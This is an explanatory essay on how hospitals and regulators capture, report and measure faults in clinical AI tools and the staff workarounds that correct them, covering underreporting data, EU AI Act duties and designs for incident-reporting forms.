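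HHS OIG's *Hospitals Did Not Capture Half of Patient Harm Events* reports that hospitals had not captured 49% of the harm events. Fierce Healthcare's *More than half of patient harm events missed by hospital surveillance systems* adds that it was unclear whether hospitals had captured another 16%, and that they had definitely captured only 94 events (35%). Staff hadn't considered 46% of the missed events to be harm, and for 18% it wasn't standard practice to record that kind of event. Hospitals missed these events mostly because of how they defined harm and what they chose to record, so even honest staff who weren't afraid to report would miss harm that everyone regards as a normal complication.

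More information was lost after events entered the system. The inspector general could tell what happened next for 48 of the captured events. Hospitals had investigated 17 of the 48, and 11 of those investigations led to changes such as staff training or closer monitoring. Federal or state rules required hospitals to report 15 of the 94 captured events to outside bodies, but the hospitals reported only five. Two of the events they failed to report to a state had contributed to a patient's death. In some cases the hospital had misunderstood the reporting criteria, and in others its staff couldn't tell whether anyone had sent a report.

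An earlier review, HHS OIG's *Hospital Incident Reporting Systems Do Not Capture Most Patient Harm* (2012), found that incident reporting systems captured only 14% of harm. The newer figure also counts harm found through other kinds of surveillance. Hospitals most often found the captured events by reviewing medical records (54%) or monitoring patients in real time (40%), neither of which requires a worker to file a report. Hospitals may well have improved since the earlier review, as the inspector general thinks the newer result suggests, but the share of harm that frontline staff report may have changed much less.

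The 49% figure doesn't apply to AI faults, because the patients were in hospital in 2018, before AI scribes and chatbots, and the reviewers were looking for harm of any kind, such as infections and bleeding. Hospitals also had to answer in 2023 about events from five years earlier, which may explain some of the unclear cases. The share missed is probably much higher for silent corrections, because a fault that a nurse corrects in time causes no harm for reviewers to find.

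Reviewers can also look directly for bad AI advice. Sebin and Karaman Sebin describe a study of 16 primary care clinics in Kenya, where reviewers found actively harmful recommendations from a language model in 115 of 1,469 patient encounters (7.8%). Sixty-seven of these recommendations appeared in the final notes, so clinicians seem to have kept about four in ten out of the record. In a later randomised trial with 9,691 patients, treatment failure after 14 days did not differ significantly between groups, and the researchers attributed no serious adverse events to the AI. An incident system that collected only reports of serious harm might therefore have received none about this tool, despite its harmful advice.

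### The safety leaders who weren't sure

In August 2026, ECRI published a survey of 124 people, most of them leaders in quality, safety, risk or compliance. It asked whether, in the past year, they had encountered an AI output that they believed was incorrect or misleading. Thirty-one per cent said yes, 34% said no and 35% were unsure. Nine per cent, or roughly 11 people, said that an AI error had reached a patient or affected a decision about care.

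The unsure group is the most interesting because their job is to know about such things. Some may have seen an output that looked odd but had no way to check it. Others may not have known whether AI had produced what they were reading, or may have heard of a problem that nobody had traced to its cause. ECRI doesn't break down the reasons. If all of the unsure respondents, who made up 35%, had met a wrong output, the share would be 66% instead of 31%.

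The "no" answers are not much more reassuring, because a compliance officer who never opens an AI draft won't see its errors, and the physicians in the experiments described earlier missed many errors in drafts they had just read. Only 37% of respondents had encountered AI scribes, the most commonly encountered tool. A survey of the nurses and doctors who use the tools every day could give quite different answers.

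The survey can't provide a national rate of AI errors. ECRI's announcement doesn't describe a random sample, and people who had seen a problem may have been more likely to respond. Even a perfect sample would have given only the share of safety leaders who remember at least one error, not the share of AI outputs that are wrong. A leader whose hospital produced a million AI notes counts the same as one who saw a single chatbot answer. ECRI also had a reason to stress the lack of data, because it was expanding its own channel for reporting AI problems when it published the results. Still, its claim that no central system tracks such errors in American healthcare fits the other evidence.

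### When reports go up

Pennsylvania's hospitals and other facilities filed 326,672 reports in 2025, 3.6% more than the year before. Reports of serious events rose by 2.4%, while reports of the most harmful events fell by 5.8%. Kepner and Jones (2026), in *Patient Safety in Acute and Ambulatory Care in 2025*, caution that such changes may come from variations in reporting. The preliminary rate for hospitals fell slightly, to 32.0 reports per 1,000 patient days, despite the higher total. This may be because hospitals treated more patients. The total also counts reports by the date of the report, while the rate counts them by the date of the event, so late reports could still raise the 2025 rate.

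Reports can rise while safety improves. Suppose 1,000 faults occur in a hospital one year and staff report 10% of them. The next year there are 800 faults, but staff report 15%. Reports go up from 100 to 120 while faults go down by a fifth. An overseer who saw only the reports would conclude that safety had worsened, and might discourage staff from reporting by asking them to explain the increase.

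The Patient Safety Authority favours the optimistic explanation. Jones says an increase more often means staff are recognising and reporting more events. The agency's director made a similar point about 2024, when reports rose by 9.5%, in Betsy Lehman Center's *Pennsylvania’s patient safety database tops 300,000 reports, a first in 2024*. That year's figures give this some support, because reports of serious events rose by 7.3% and reports of the most harmful events by only 1.1%, as one would expect if staff had become more willing to report minor problems. But the authority works to increase reporting, so it has an interest in this explanation, and the same pattern would appear if minor problems had become more common.

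Counting only the worst events doesn't fully solve the problem, because the inspector general found that hospitals were no more likely to capture severe harm than temporary harm. To tell better reporting from worse safety, someone would have to review a random sample of patients' records every year and check how many of the events in them had a matching report.

The number of reports that name AI is likely to rise over the next few years, regardless of how well the tools work. More staff will be using them, and the authority has asked hospitals to write "AI" and the product's name in any report where AI played a part. A hospital that follows this advice will appear to have more AI faults than a neighbour that doesn't.

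## How oversight and incident reporting can account for workarounds

Suppose a safety committee learns that nurses on one ward scan copied wristbands. It could order them to stop, teach them to do it safely, fix whatever makes the real wristbands hard to scan, or start counting the copies. Each policy is defensible, but they differ in how much the committee will know about its scanners a year later.

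### Four policies and what they cost

The case for enforcing the procedure is that a check protects patients only when staff carry it out. The wrong drugs that scanning stopped in Norway suggest that the person who skips a check is badly placed to judge whether skipping it is safe. When everyone on a ward scans the real wristband, a committee can also trust the resulting data.

The main problem with enforcing a procedure is that staff may not have enough time or people to follow it. One Australian nurse in *I know I shouldn't but …* thought that if two nurses went to the bedside for every intravenous drug, as policy required, patients would die waiting for their medicines. That may be an exaggeration, but nurses in the same study also described patients whose drug orders had expired when no doctor was available to renew them. Nurses then had to choose between leaving the patient untreated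 and breaking the rule, which could get them disciplined. Enforcement can also lead staff to hide their workarounds. If a manager punishes missed scans but doesn't replace faulty wristbands, nurses have a good reason to keep copies to scan instead.

A hospital can instead accept that staff will adapt and teach them to do it well. The Australian researchers suggest sorting policies like traffic lights, an idea they borrow from antibiotic prescribing. Staff could work around a green policy when doing so helped the patient, and an orange one with guidance from a senior colleague, but never a red one. Student nurses would also learn about workarounds. This approach would suit the isolation rooms where nurses leave the computer outside, because the nurses could discuss the practice openly and agree on the best substitute check.

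However, once a hospital accepts a workaround, it may stop looking for the cause. If nurses may leave the computer at the door, the hospital has less reason to buy one that is easy to disinfect. An orange policy also assumes that a senior colleague is free to advise, which may not be true at night. The researchers have proposed the traffic light but have not tested it.

Fixing the staffing and the design removes the reason for the workaround. Sometimes the fix is to remove a rule. The Australian paper cites research suggesting that a second nurse's check at the bedside adds little safety unless that nurse checks independently. A hospital that dropped second checks that aren't independent would free nurses for more useful ones. The paper also cites a 2020 study by Tucker and colleagues, which suggests that workarounds can improve patients' outcomes when staff use them to get past operational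 failures, but are associated with worse outcomes when staff use them to avoid a process. A manager could therefore use reports of workarounds for broken equipment to decide what to repair.

Repairs cost money, and extra staff cost money every year. A new scanner may bring problems of its own, as the longer loading belt did in the British pharmacies. Unnecessary rules are hard to remove too, because staff and managers feel safer with them even when there is little evidence that they work.

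The fourth policy is to record workarounds as data about the system. Without a record, the committee can't tell whether enforcement has stopped the copying or hidden it, or whether new wristbands have made any difference. But recording takes time from workers who are already compensating for the machine, and it gives managers information they could use against those workers. It also does no good if nobody acts on the results.

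The best response depends on the workaround. If the cause is a flat scanner battery, the scanner needs repair. Scanning copied wristbands is dangerous enough to forbid, but the hospital should first make sure the real ones scan reliably. Leaving a computer outside an isolation room may be worth accepting. In all three cases, the committee would benefit from first counting how often staff use the workaround, because they will be less willing to admit to it after the hospital has banned it.

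### What hospitals and safety organisations do now

Duke Health manages more than 100 algorithms, according to Nicoleta Economou, who directs its AI evaluation and governance programme. She told an event in March 2026 that Duke was adding a flag to its existing safety reporting system so that staff could mark a report as involving AI (Healthcare Innovation). Joyce, Economou and Silcox (2026), in *AI Safety in Health Systems*, describe what follows:

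1. Someone files an ordinary safety report and flags it.
2. A clinical reviewer for AI and a monitor from the governance team join the usual review. They work with the tool's two designated owners, one responsible for its clinical use and one for the model.
3. The clinical reviewer records the severity, the root cause and the potential for harm, including cases where somebody limited the harm or none occurred.
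4. The owners make the necessary changes, and serious cases go to the leaders of AI governance.

A separate log records concerns that are not safety events, such as a tool that is awkward to use or doesn't fit the way a ward works. Duke's dashboards show trends by tool, location and severity, with categories for "mitigated harm" and near misses. Duke's figures would therefore have a category for a fault that a nurse corrected, which most of the systems described so far lack.

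A fault appears among the flagged reports only if somebody reports it and recognises that AI was involved. Economou runs the programme and co-wrote the paper, which explains the design but does not evaluate it. The flag is also new, so it may be some time before anyone can compare the number of flagged reports with the number of faults.

MedStar Health has a similar channel, which Raj Ratwani calls "a weak solution" because staff may not realise that AI was involved. Joyce and colleagues note that patients and their families are often the first to detect harm, but that most clinical AI is invisible to them.

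Ratwani wants MedStar to test its AI tools repeatedly, much as hospitals test clinical decision support with Leapfrog's evaluation tool. With that tool, a hospital enters orders for invented patients and sees whether its software warns about the dangerous ones. This kind of test can find faults that clinicians haven't noticed or aren't willing to report. But if MedStar tests only the software, it won't learn how often clinicians catch the faults. To measure that too, it would have to show clinicians some of the faulty output.

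In 2025 the Joint Commission issued guidance on the responsible use of AI with the Coalition for Health AI, an organisation that develops shared standards for the field. As Joyce and colleagues summarise it, the guidance treats unsafe recommendations, declining performance and near misses as patient safety events. A hospital that adopted this definition would count a dangerous AI draft as a safety event even if a doctor corrected it before sending, but the hospital would still need a way to find out about the correction.

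ECRI's reporting channel for AI problems, which it expanded in 2026, explicitly accepts reports of errors that someone caught before they reached a patient. Reporting is free and confidential. ECRI says it investigates every submission and tells the sender what it found. When it identifies a risk, it publishes a hazard report and informs manufacturers, hospitals and regulators. Replying to the sender is valuable because a nurse who never hears back has little reason to report again. But the nurse may have to file a second report outside the hospital's system, and probably won't do that for something like a robot stuck at a door.

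The American College of Radiology runs a registry that automatically collects outcome data on certain AI tools from participating organisations, so it doesn't need individual reports. The registry sends each organisation its own results. With data from many hospitals, it can spot a decline in a tool's performance sooner than one hospital could. This approach would be harder to use for AI scribes, because there is usually no later test result to compare with a clinical note.

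### Must anyone report a fault that staff corrected?

Suppose again that software misses a bleed on a head scan and a radiologist finds it in time. Whether anyone has to report the miss depends on who knows about the fault and which law covers the software.

| Rule | Who must act | Does it cover the corrected fault? |
|---|---|---|
| US device reporting | Hospital | No, reporting is voluntary |
| US device reporting | Manufacturer | Yes, if it learns of the fault and a repeat would be likely to cause death or serious injury |
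| EU AI Act, serious incidents | Provider | Usually no, because no serious harm followed |
| EU AI Act, monitoring | Deployer | Only if the fault suggests that normal use may be unsafe |
| EU medical device law | Manufacturer | Possibly, if the fault might have led to death or serious harm |

Joyce and colleagues point out that many documentation tools fall outside the FDA's authority, and some outside US federal regulation altogether. A doctor who deletes an invented symptom from an AI scribe's draft may have corrected a fault that no federal device rule requires anyone to report.

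The EU's AI Act distinguishes between a provider, such as the company that develops a system, and a deployer, such as the hospital that uses it. Article 73 requires the provider of a high-risk system to report a serious incident within 15 days of becoming aware of it. The limit is ten days for a death and two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure or a widespread infringement of people's rights and interests.

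Under the EU AI Act, an incident or malfunction counts as serious only if it leads to actual harm, such as death, serious damage to someone's health or a breach of fundamental rights. The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) states that the Act contains no duty to report ordinary "incidents", and it lists misclassifications and sharp drops in accuracy among its examples of incidents or malfunctions. The Commission wants a high threshold because authorities would otherwise keep receiving reports that needed no action. It also wants the duty to work as an early warning system, but the warning may be late if companies report only after someone has been seriously harmed.

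It is less clear whether an error corrected late would count. Under the draft, serious harm can include unplanned medical treatment to prevent a life-threatening illness or lasting impairment. If a doctor caught an AI error only after the patient began to get worse, and had to operate to prevent permanent damage, the event could count even though the patient recovered.

The draft could also exclude some harm that follows a workaround. It limits the provider's responsibility to intended use and reasonably foreseeable misuse, and excludes unexpected use and unexpected user errors. A company might argue that a nurse who bypassed its software had used it wrongly. Research on workarounds weakens that argument, because a practice that researchers have seen in several hospitals is hard to call unexpected.

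Providers of medical devices report only breaches of fundamental rights under the AI Act, and report harm to health under device law, according to the law firm Taylor Wessing (2025). The EU's medical device regulation defines a serious incident more broadly than the AI Act does, and includes malfunctions that might have led to death or a serious decline in health. It also covers errors that users make because of a device's ergonomic features. Device law is therefore more likely than the AI Act to require a report of the missed bleed, provided the manufacturer finds out about it.

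As deployers, hospitals have their own duties under the European Commission's *Article 26*. They must assign human oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. They must also monitor the system and keep its logs for at least six months. If they have reason to think that using the system as instructed may present a risk, they must tell the provider and the authorities and suspend its use. They must inform the provider of a serious incident immediately, which means within 24 hours under the draft guidance, according to Taylor Wessing.

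This monitoring duty is the part of the Act most likely to cover corrected faults. If radiologists at one hospital caught 30 bleeds in a month that the AI had missed, the hospital would have reason to suspect a risk even though no patient had been harmed. But the hospital might not know about the 30 cases, because Article 26 doesn't require it to count corrections. The article also doesn't require it to measure how many errors its human overseers catch. A hospital could appoint a trained, well-supported doctor who still misses most of the errors in AI drafts, as the physicians in the patient-message simulation did.

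Most of these duties are not yet in effect. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which came into force in July 2026, postponed the rules that define high-risk systems and set out deployers' duties. Those rules will apply from 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act, such as recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Article 73 applies from 2 August 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 73*. But it covers only high-risk systems, so it probably has little practical effect until the rules defining those systems apply.

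The high-risk rules will not apply to systems already on the market unless their makers significantly change the design after the relevant date. Systems intended for public authorities are an exception and must comply by 2 August 2030 (Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*). A prediction tool that a private hospital bought in 2026 could therefore stay outside these rules for years.

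Delivery robots will come under the machinery rules instead, because the 2026 regulation moved machinery out of the AI Act's main high-risk regime. The Commission must add equivalent requirements to the machinery rules by August 2028, including ones on monitoring and serious incidents. These will cover AI that acts as a safety component, which might include a robot's system for avoiding people but probably not software that only makes its routes more efficient. Even under the new rules, nobody is likely to have to tell a regulator that a porter frees a robot from the same doorway every morning.

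### Measures for each kind of lost information

The law requires few reports of corrected faults, so hospitals that want to know about them will mostly have to collect the information themselves. The table gives a rough judgement of which measures would help with each of the four kinds of information loss described earlier. This judgement is based on how the measures work, not on trials comparing them.

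| Measure | Unreported fixes | Bypassed safeguards | Normal-looking records | Quiet disuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-tap reports | Yes | Partly | No | No |
| Counts of human help per task | Yes | No | Partly | No |
| Review of edits and overrides | Partly | Partly | No | Partly |
| Direct observation | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Planted test cases | Yes | Yes | No | Partly |
| Protection from blame | Partly | Partly | Partly | Partly |

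Joyce and colleagues suggest a thumbs-up or thumbs-down button for AI output that seems inaccurate or strange. Using it takes almost no effort, but a thumbs-down doesn't show what was wrong. Clinicians at two American health systems left far more feedback in the override box than through a separate window, so the button also has to be on the screen the worker is already using. A nurse who no longer opens the tool won't see the button.

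Overseers can count how often people help an autonomous system, which most vendors' totals leave out. The simplest measure is the assistance rate, the share of attempted tasks in which a person had to step in. Robots A and B in the earlier example looked equally reliable, but their assistance rates of 14% and 1% would let a buyer tell them apart.

The hospital and the vendor would have to agree on what counts as help. They would need to count planned help, such as meeting a meal robot at the lift, separately from rescues, such as dragging it out of a doorway. Vendors may not volunteer either number. Ratwani says contracts for electronic health records typically protect the vendor from liability and leave the hospital responsible for mistakes, and he sees the same happening with AI. He wants vendors to share that responsibility. A hospital could start by making reporting these counts a condition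 of purchase.

Reviewers can check overrides and edits using records that staff create anyway. Comments on faulty alerts have already led to repairs, and a hospital that keeps a scribe's drafts can compare them with the signed notes. This shifts work from frontline staff to reviewers, and it can take them a long time. If a reviewer needs 15 minutes to compare a recording, a draft and a signed note, 100 notes take 25 hours. The hospital also has to keep recordings of private consultations, so it needs patients' permission and a date for deleting them.

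Direct observation is the only measure in the table that could reveal all four kinds of loss, but it is expensive. It is also better for finding workarounds than for ruling them out, especially when the sample is small. If an observer watches 100 randomly chosen doses and sees no copied wristbands, the true share could still be as high as about 3%. (When no cases are seen, a standard rule of thumb puts the upper limit, at 95% confidence, at three divided by the number of observations.) At a hospital that gives 300,000 doses a month, 3% would be 9,000 doses.

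With planted test cases, a hospital can estimate how many faults its staff catch. Suppose it inserts 50 errors into scribe drafts and doctors correct 35, a catch rate of 70%. In the same month doctors sign 10,000 real notes, and an audit suggests that about 60 of them contain a serious AI error. By the earlier formula, the number of errors left is:

10,000 × f × (1 − c) = 60

With a catch rate (c) of 0.7, the fault rate (f) is 2%. The AI made serious errors in about 200 drafts, and doctors quietly corrected 140 of them. Because the catch rate comes from only 50 test cases, its true value could plausibly be anywhere from 56% to 81%. The fault rate could therefore be between about 1.4% and 3.1%, even if the audit figure is exact.

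The calculation also assumes that planted errors are as easy to spot as real ones. The hospital must keep planted errors out of patients' records, perhaps by using invented patients or by removing any missed ones before the note is filed. Doctors may still resent the tests, particularly if managers use the scores to rank them.

Protection from blame makes the other measures more likely to work. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2026) cites a survey in which 72% of physicians said they would be more likely to file incident reports if courts could not obtain them. This is only what physicians say they would do, but it fits the fear of punishment that nurses describe elsewhere. A hospital can promise not to discipline staff for faults they report, except in cases of recklessness or deliberate harm. It can't make that promise for prosecutors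 or licensing boards, as staff who followed RaDonda Vaught's trial know.

### A report form for a delivery robot

A good form asks the worker only for what the machine can't record. In a hypothetical example, a robot carrying linen stops at a fire door at 7:42 a.m. A porter holds the door open, and the robot moves on. Its screen then shows the question "What helped?" above five large buttons.

| Field | Who fills it in | Example |
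|---|---|---|
| Robot, software version and task | Robot | Robot 3, version 8.1, linen to Ward 6 |
| Time, place and length of stop | Robot | 7:42 a.m., fire door on Level 2, 4 minutes |
| What helped? | Porter, one tap | Held a door or lift |
| Could this have harmed someone? | Porter, optional | No |
| Comment | Porter, optional | "Does this every morning" |
| Reporter's name | Nobody, unless the porter wants a reply | Blank |

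The other four buttons are "Moved something out of the way", "Pushed or restarted the robot", "Took the load myself" and "Something else". The software should change their order from time to time, because people in a hurry may press whichever comes first, as some London nurses seem to have done with the scanning menu. If the porter answers "Yes" or "Not sure" when asked about harm, the form opens a full safety report with the robot's details and the AI flag already filled in. The porter doesn't have to work out whether AI was involved, which removes the problem Ratwani describes, at least for robots.

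A tap and a glance take perhaps ten seconds. Recording Robot A's 140 rescues this way would take the staff a combined total of about 23 minutes a month, compared with more than 23 hours if each rescue required a ten-minute report.

The form is also useful when porters ignore it, because the robot records every long stop. If the robot moved on after 140 stops but porters filled in the form for only 50, 90 are unexplained. Some of those will have ended without help, for instance when a visitor moved out of the way. An observer could watch a sample of stops to see how many needed help, then estimate how many rescues go unreported.

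Someone has to be responsible for acting on the results. If 60 of the 140 rescues happened at the same fire door, the estates department could adjust the door to stay open longer. If that prevented all 60 stops, Robot A's fault rate would fall from 15% to 9% without any change to the robot. A notice beside the door describing the change would show the porters that their taps had helped.

A form for an AI scribe would need a different question, because doctors may edit a sentence that is wrong or one that is just badly phrased. When a doctor deletes or changes a clinical fact, the software could show two small buttons, "AI was wrong" and "My preference", and save the original sentence with the answer. It should not show them for every edit, or doctors will dismiss them as they do other alerts. The note should also include the tool's name and version, so that a nurse who finds an error two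 days later can see that AI drafted it. Neither step would catch an omission the doctor didn't notice.

### Surveillance and unpaid work

Records of how often staff rescue a machine also show where the staff were and what they were doing. The two Australian hospitals show how much the presentation of such data matters. At one, nurses took the overdue-drug alerts beside patients' names as signs of personal failure. At the other, the alert appeared only when someone opened the patient's chart, and a team of nurses shared responsibility. Those nurses generally saw the alert as a useful reminder.

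The hospitals differed in other ways, so the display may not explain the whole contrast. Even so, if managers rank porters by how often they help a robot, some will stop pressing the button and others may stop helping. The workaround log will then show fewer rescues, and managers may think the robots have improved.

A hospital can reduce this risk by reporting the counts for each machine and location, not for each worker. Someone who works a night shift alone would still be easy to identify, so managers might see only monthly totals. Staff representatives could see the same figures and have a say in how the hospital uses them. Article 26 of the AI Act will require employers to tell workers and their representatives before using a high-risk system in the workplace, but it doesn't give workers a veto over what managers do with the system's logs.

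A hospital sometimes has to know who was involved, such as when someone pours food into a robot or takes a controlled drug. It should investigate these incidents through a separate process with its own rules, because staff may never trust the help log again if the hospital searches it for culprits even once.

Logging workarounds can also add to staff's unpaid work. A nurse who stays late to finish her work gains nothing from a form that keeps her there longer. Before introducing a form, the hospital should multiply the time it takes to complete by the expected number of reports, add the reviewers' time and put the total in someone's budget. It could also set an end date for the reporting. Once the fire door is fixed, porters have little reason to report it every day, and a two-week count every few months would show whether the problem had come back.

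Some workers may welcome the count. The British pharmacy assistants, whose extra work managers overlooked, could have used it to argue for hiring another colleague, though managers might still have refused. The same figures could also lead a hospital to scrap the robot, or to make rescuing it a permanent duty without extra pay.

### What carries over beyond hospitals

General-purpose AI, such as a chatbot that can write both code and letters, creates the same problem on a much larger scale. A programmer may delete a faulty function written by AI, or a clerk may fix a date it made up, without reporting the error. Wei and Heim compare incident reporting in nine American industries, including aviation, rail, nuclear power, pesticides and healthcare, to see what might work for general-purpose AI.

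Some reporting systems help people learn, while others hold someone responsible. Few do both, because the threat of a fine discourages the reports that people could learn from. This supports separate channels for hospitals too, with a porter's tap going to a system for learning and a death going to one where a regulator can act.

Near misses are valuable for learning because there are so many of them. In a hospital study that Wei and Heim cite, 82% of reported incidents did no harm and fewer than 1% did major harm. In most industries, mandatory reporting rules mainly cover severe cases, so learning about the rest depends on voluntary reports.

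The best-known voluntary reporting system is the Aviation Safety Reporting System in the United States. The Federal Aviation Administration regulates airlines, but it chose NASA, which has no power over them, to run the system. NASA removes details that would identify the reporter, and with certain exceptions the regulator can't use the reports to punish anyone. The system has received more than two million reports since 1975.

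American railways copied aviation's confidential reporting system, with NASA again in charge, but only 23 of about 800 railway companies joined, and some later left because they thought it was ineffective. Confidentiality alone is evidently not enough to make such a system work. Aviation had involved the industry early in the design, and people who filed reports could see that hazards were publicised as a result.

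Wei and Heim doubt that AI companies would cooperate as readily as airlines, because AI companies compete fiercely and are reluctant to share details of their models. Some of aviation's other voluntary programmes also depend on trade unions, which barely exist in the AI industry. Hospitals may be better placed in this respect, since many nurses belong to unions or professional associations that could help design a reporting system and defend the people who use it.

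Knowledge of AI faults is also scattered among users, developers and the organisations in between. Wei and Heim compare this with pesticides, where farm workers, doctors, poison centres and several government agencies all hold part of the evidence. They suggest several channels for different groups, with shared standards so that someone can combine the reports. In American cybersecurity, which lacks that coordination, 22 federal agencies have at least 45 reporting requirements, some of them duplicates. A hospital could easily make the same mistake by asking a nurse to report one AI error to the ward manager, the AI team, the vendor and ECRI.

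The wording of a reporting duty can also let companies avoid reporting. Some American states once exempted companies from reporting a data breach if the stolen data was encrypted, and companies used the exemption even when thieves had also taken the key. After states closed the loophole, consumer complaints about data breaches fell by 13.1%. An AI rule that excludes "user error" could create a similar loophole. A company whose chatbot gives a wrong answer might blame the user for not checking it, and a company that sells an AI scribe might blame the doctor who signed an incorrect note for not checking it.
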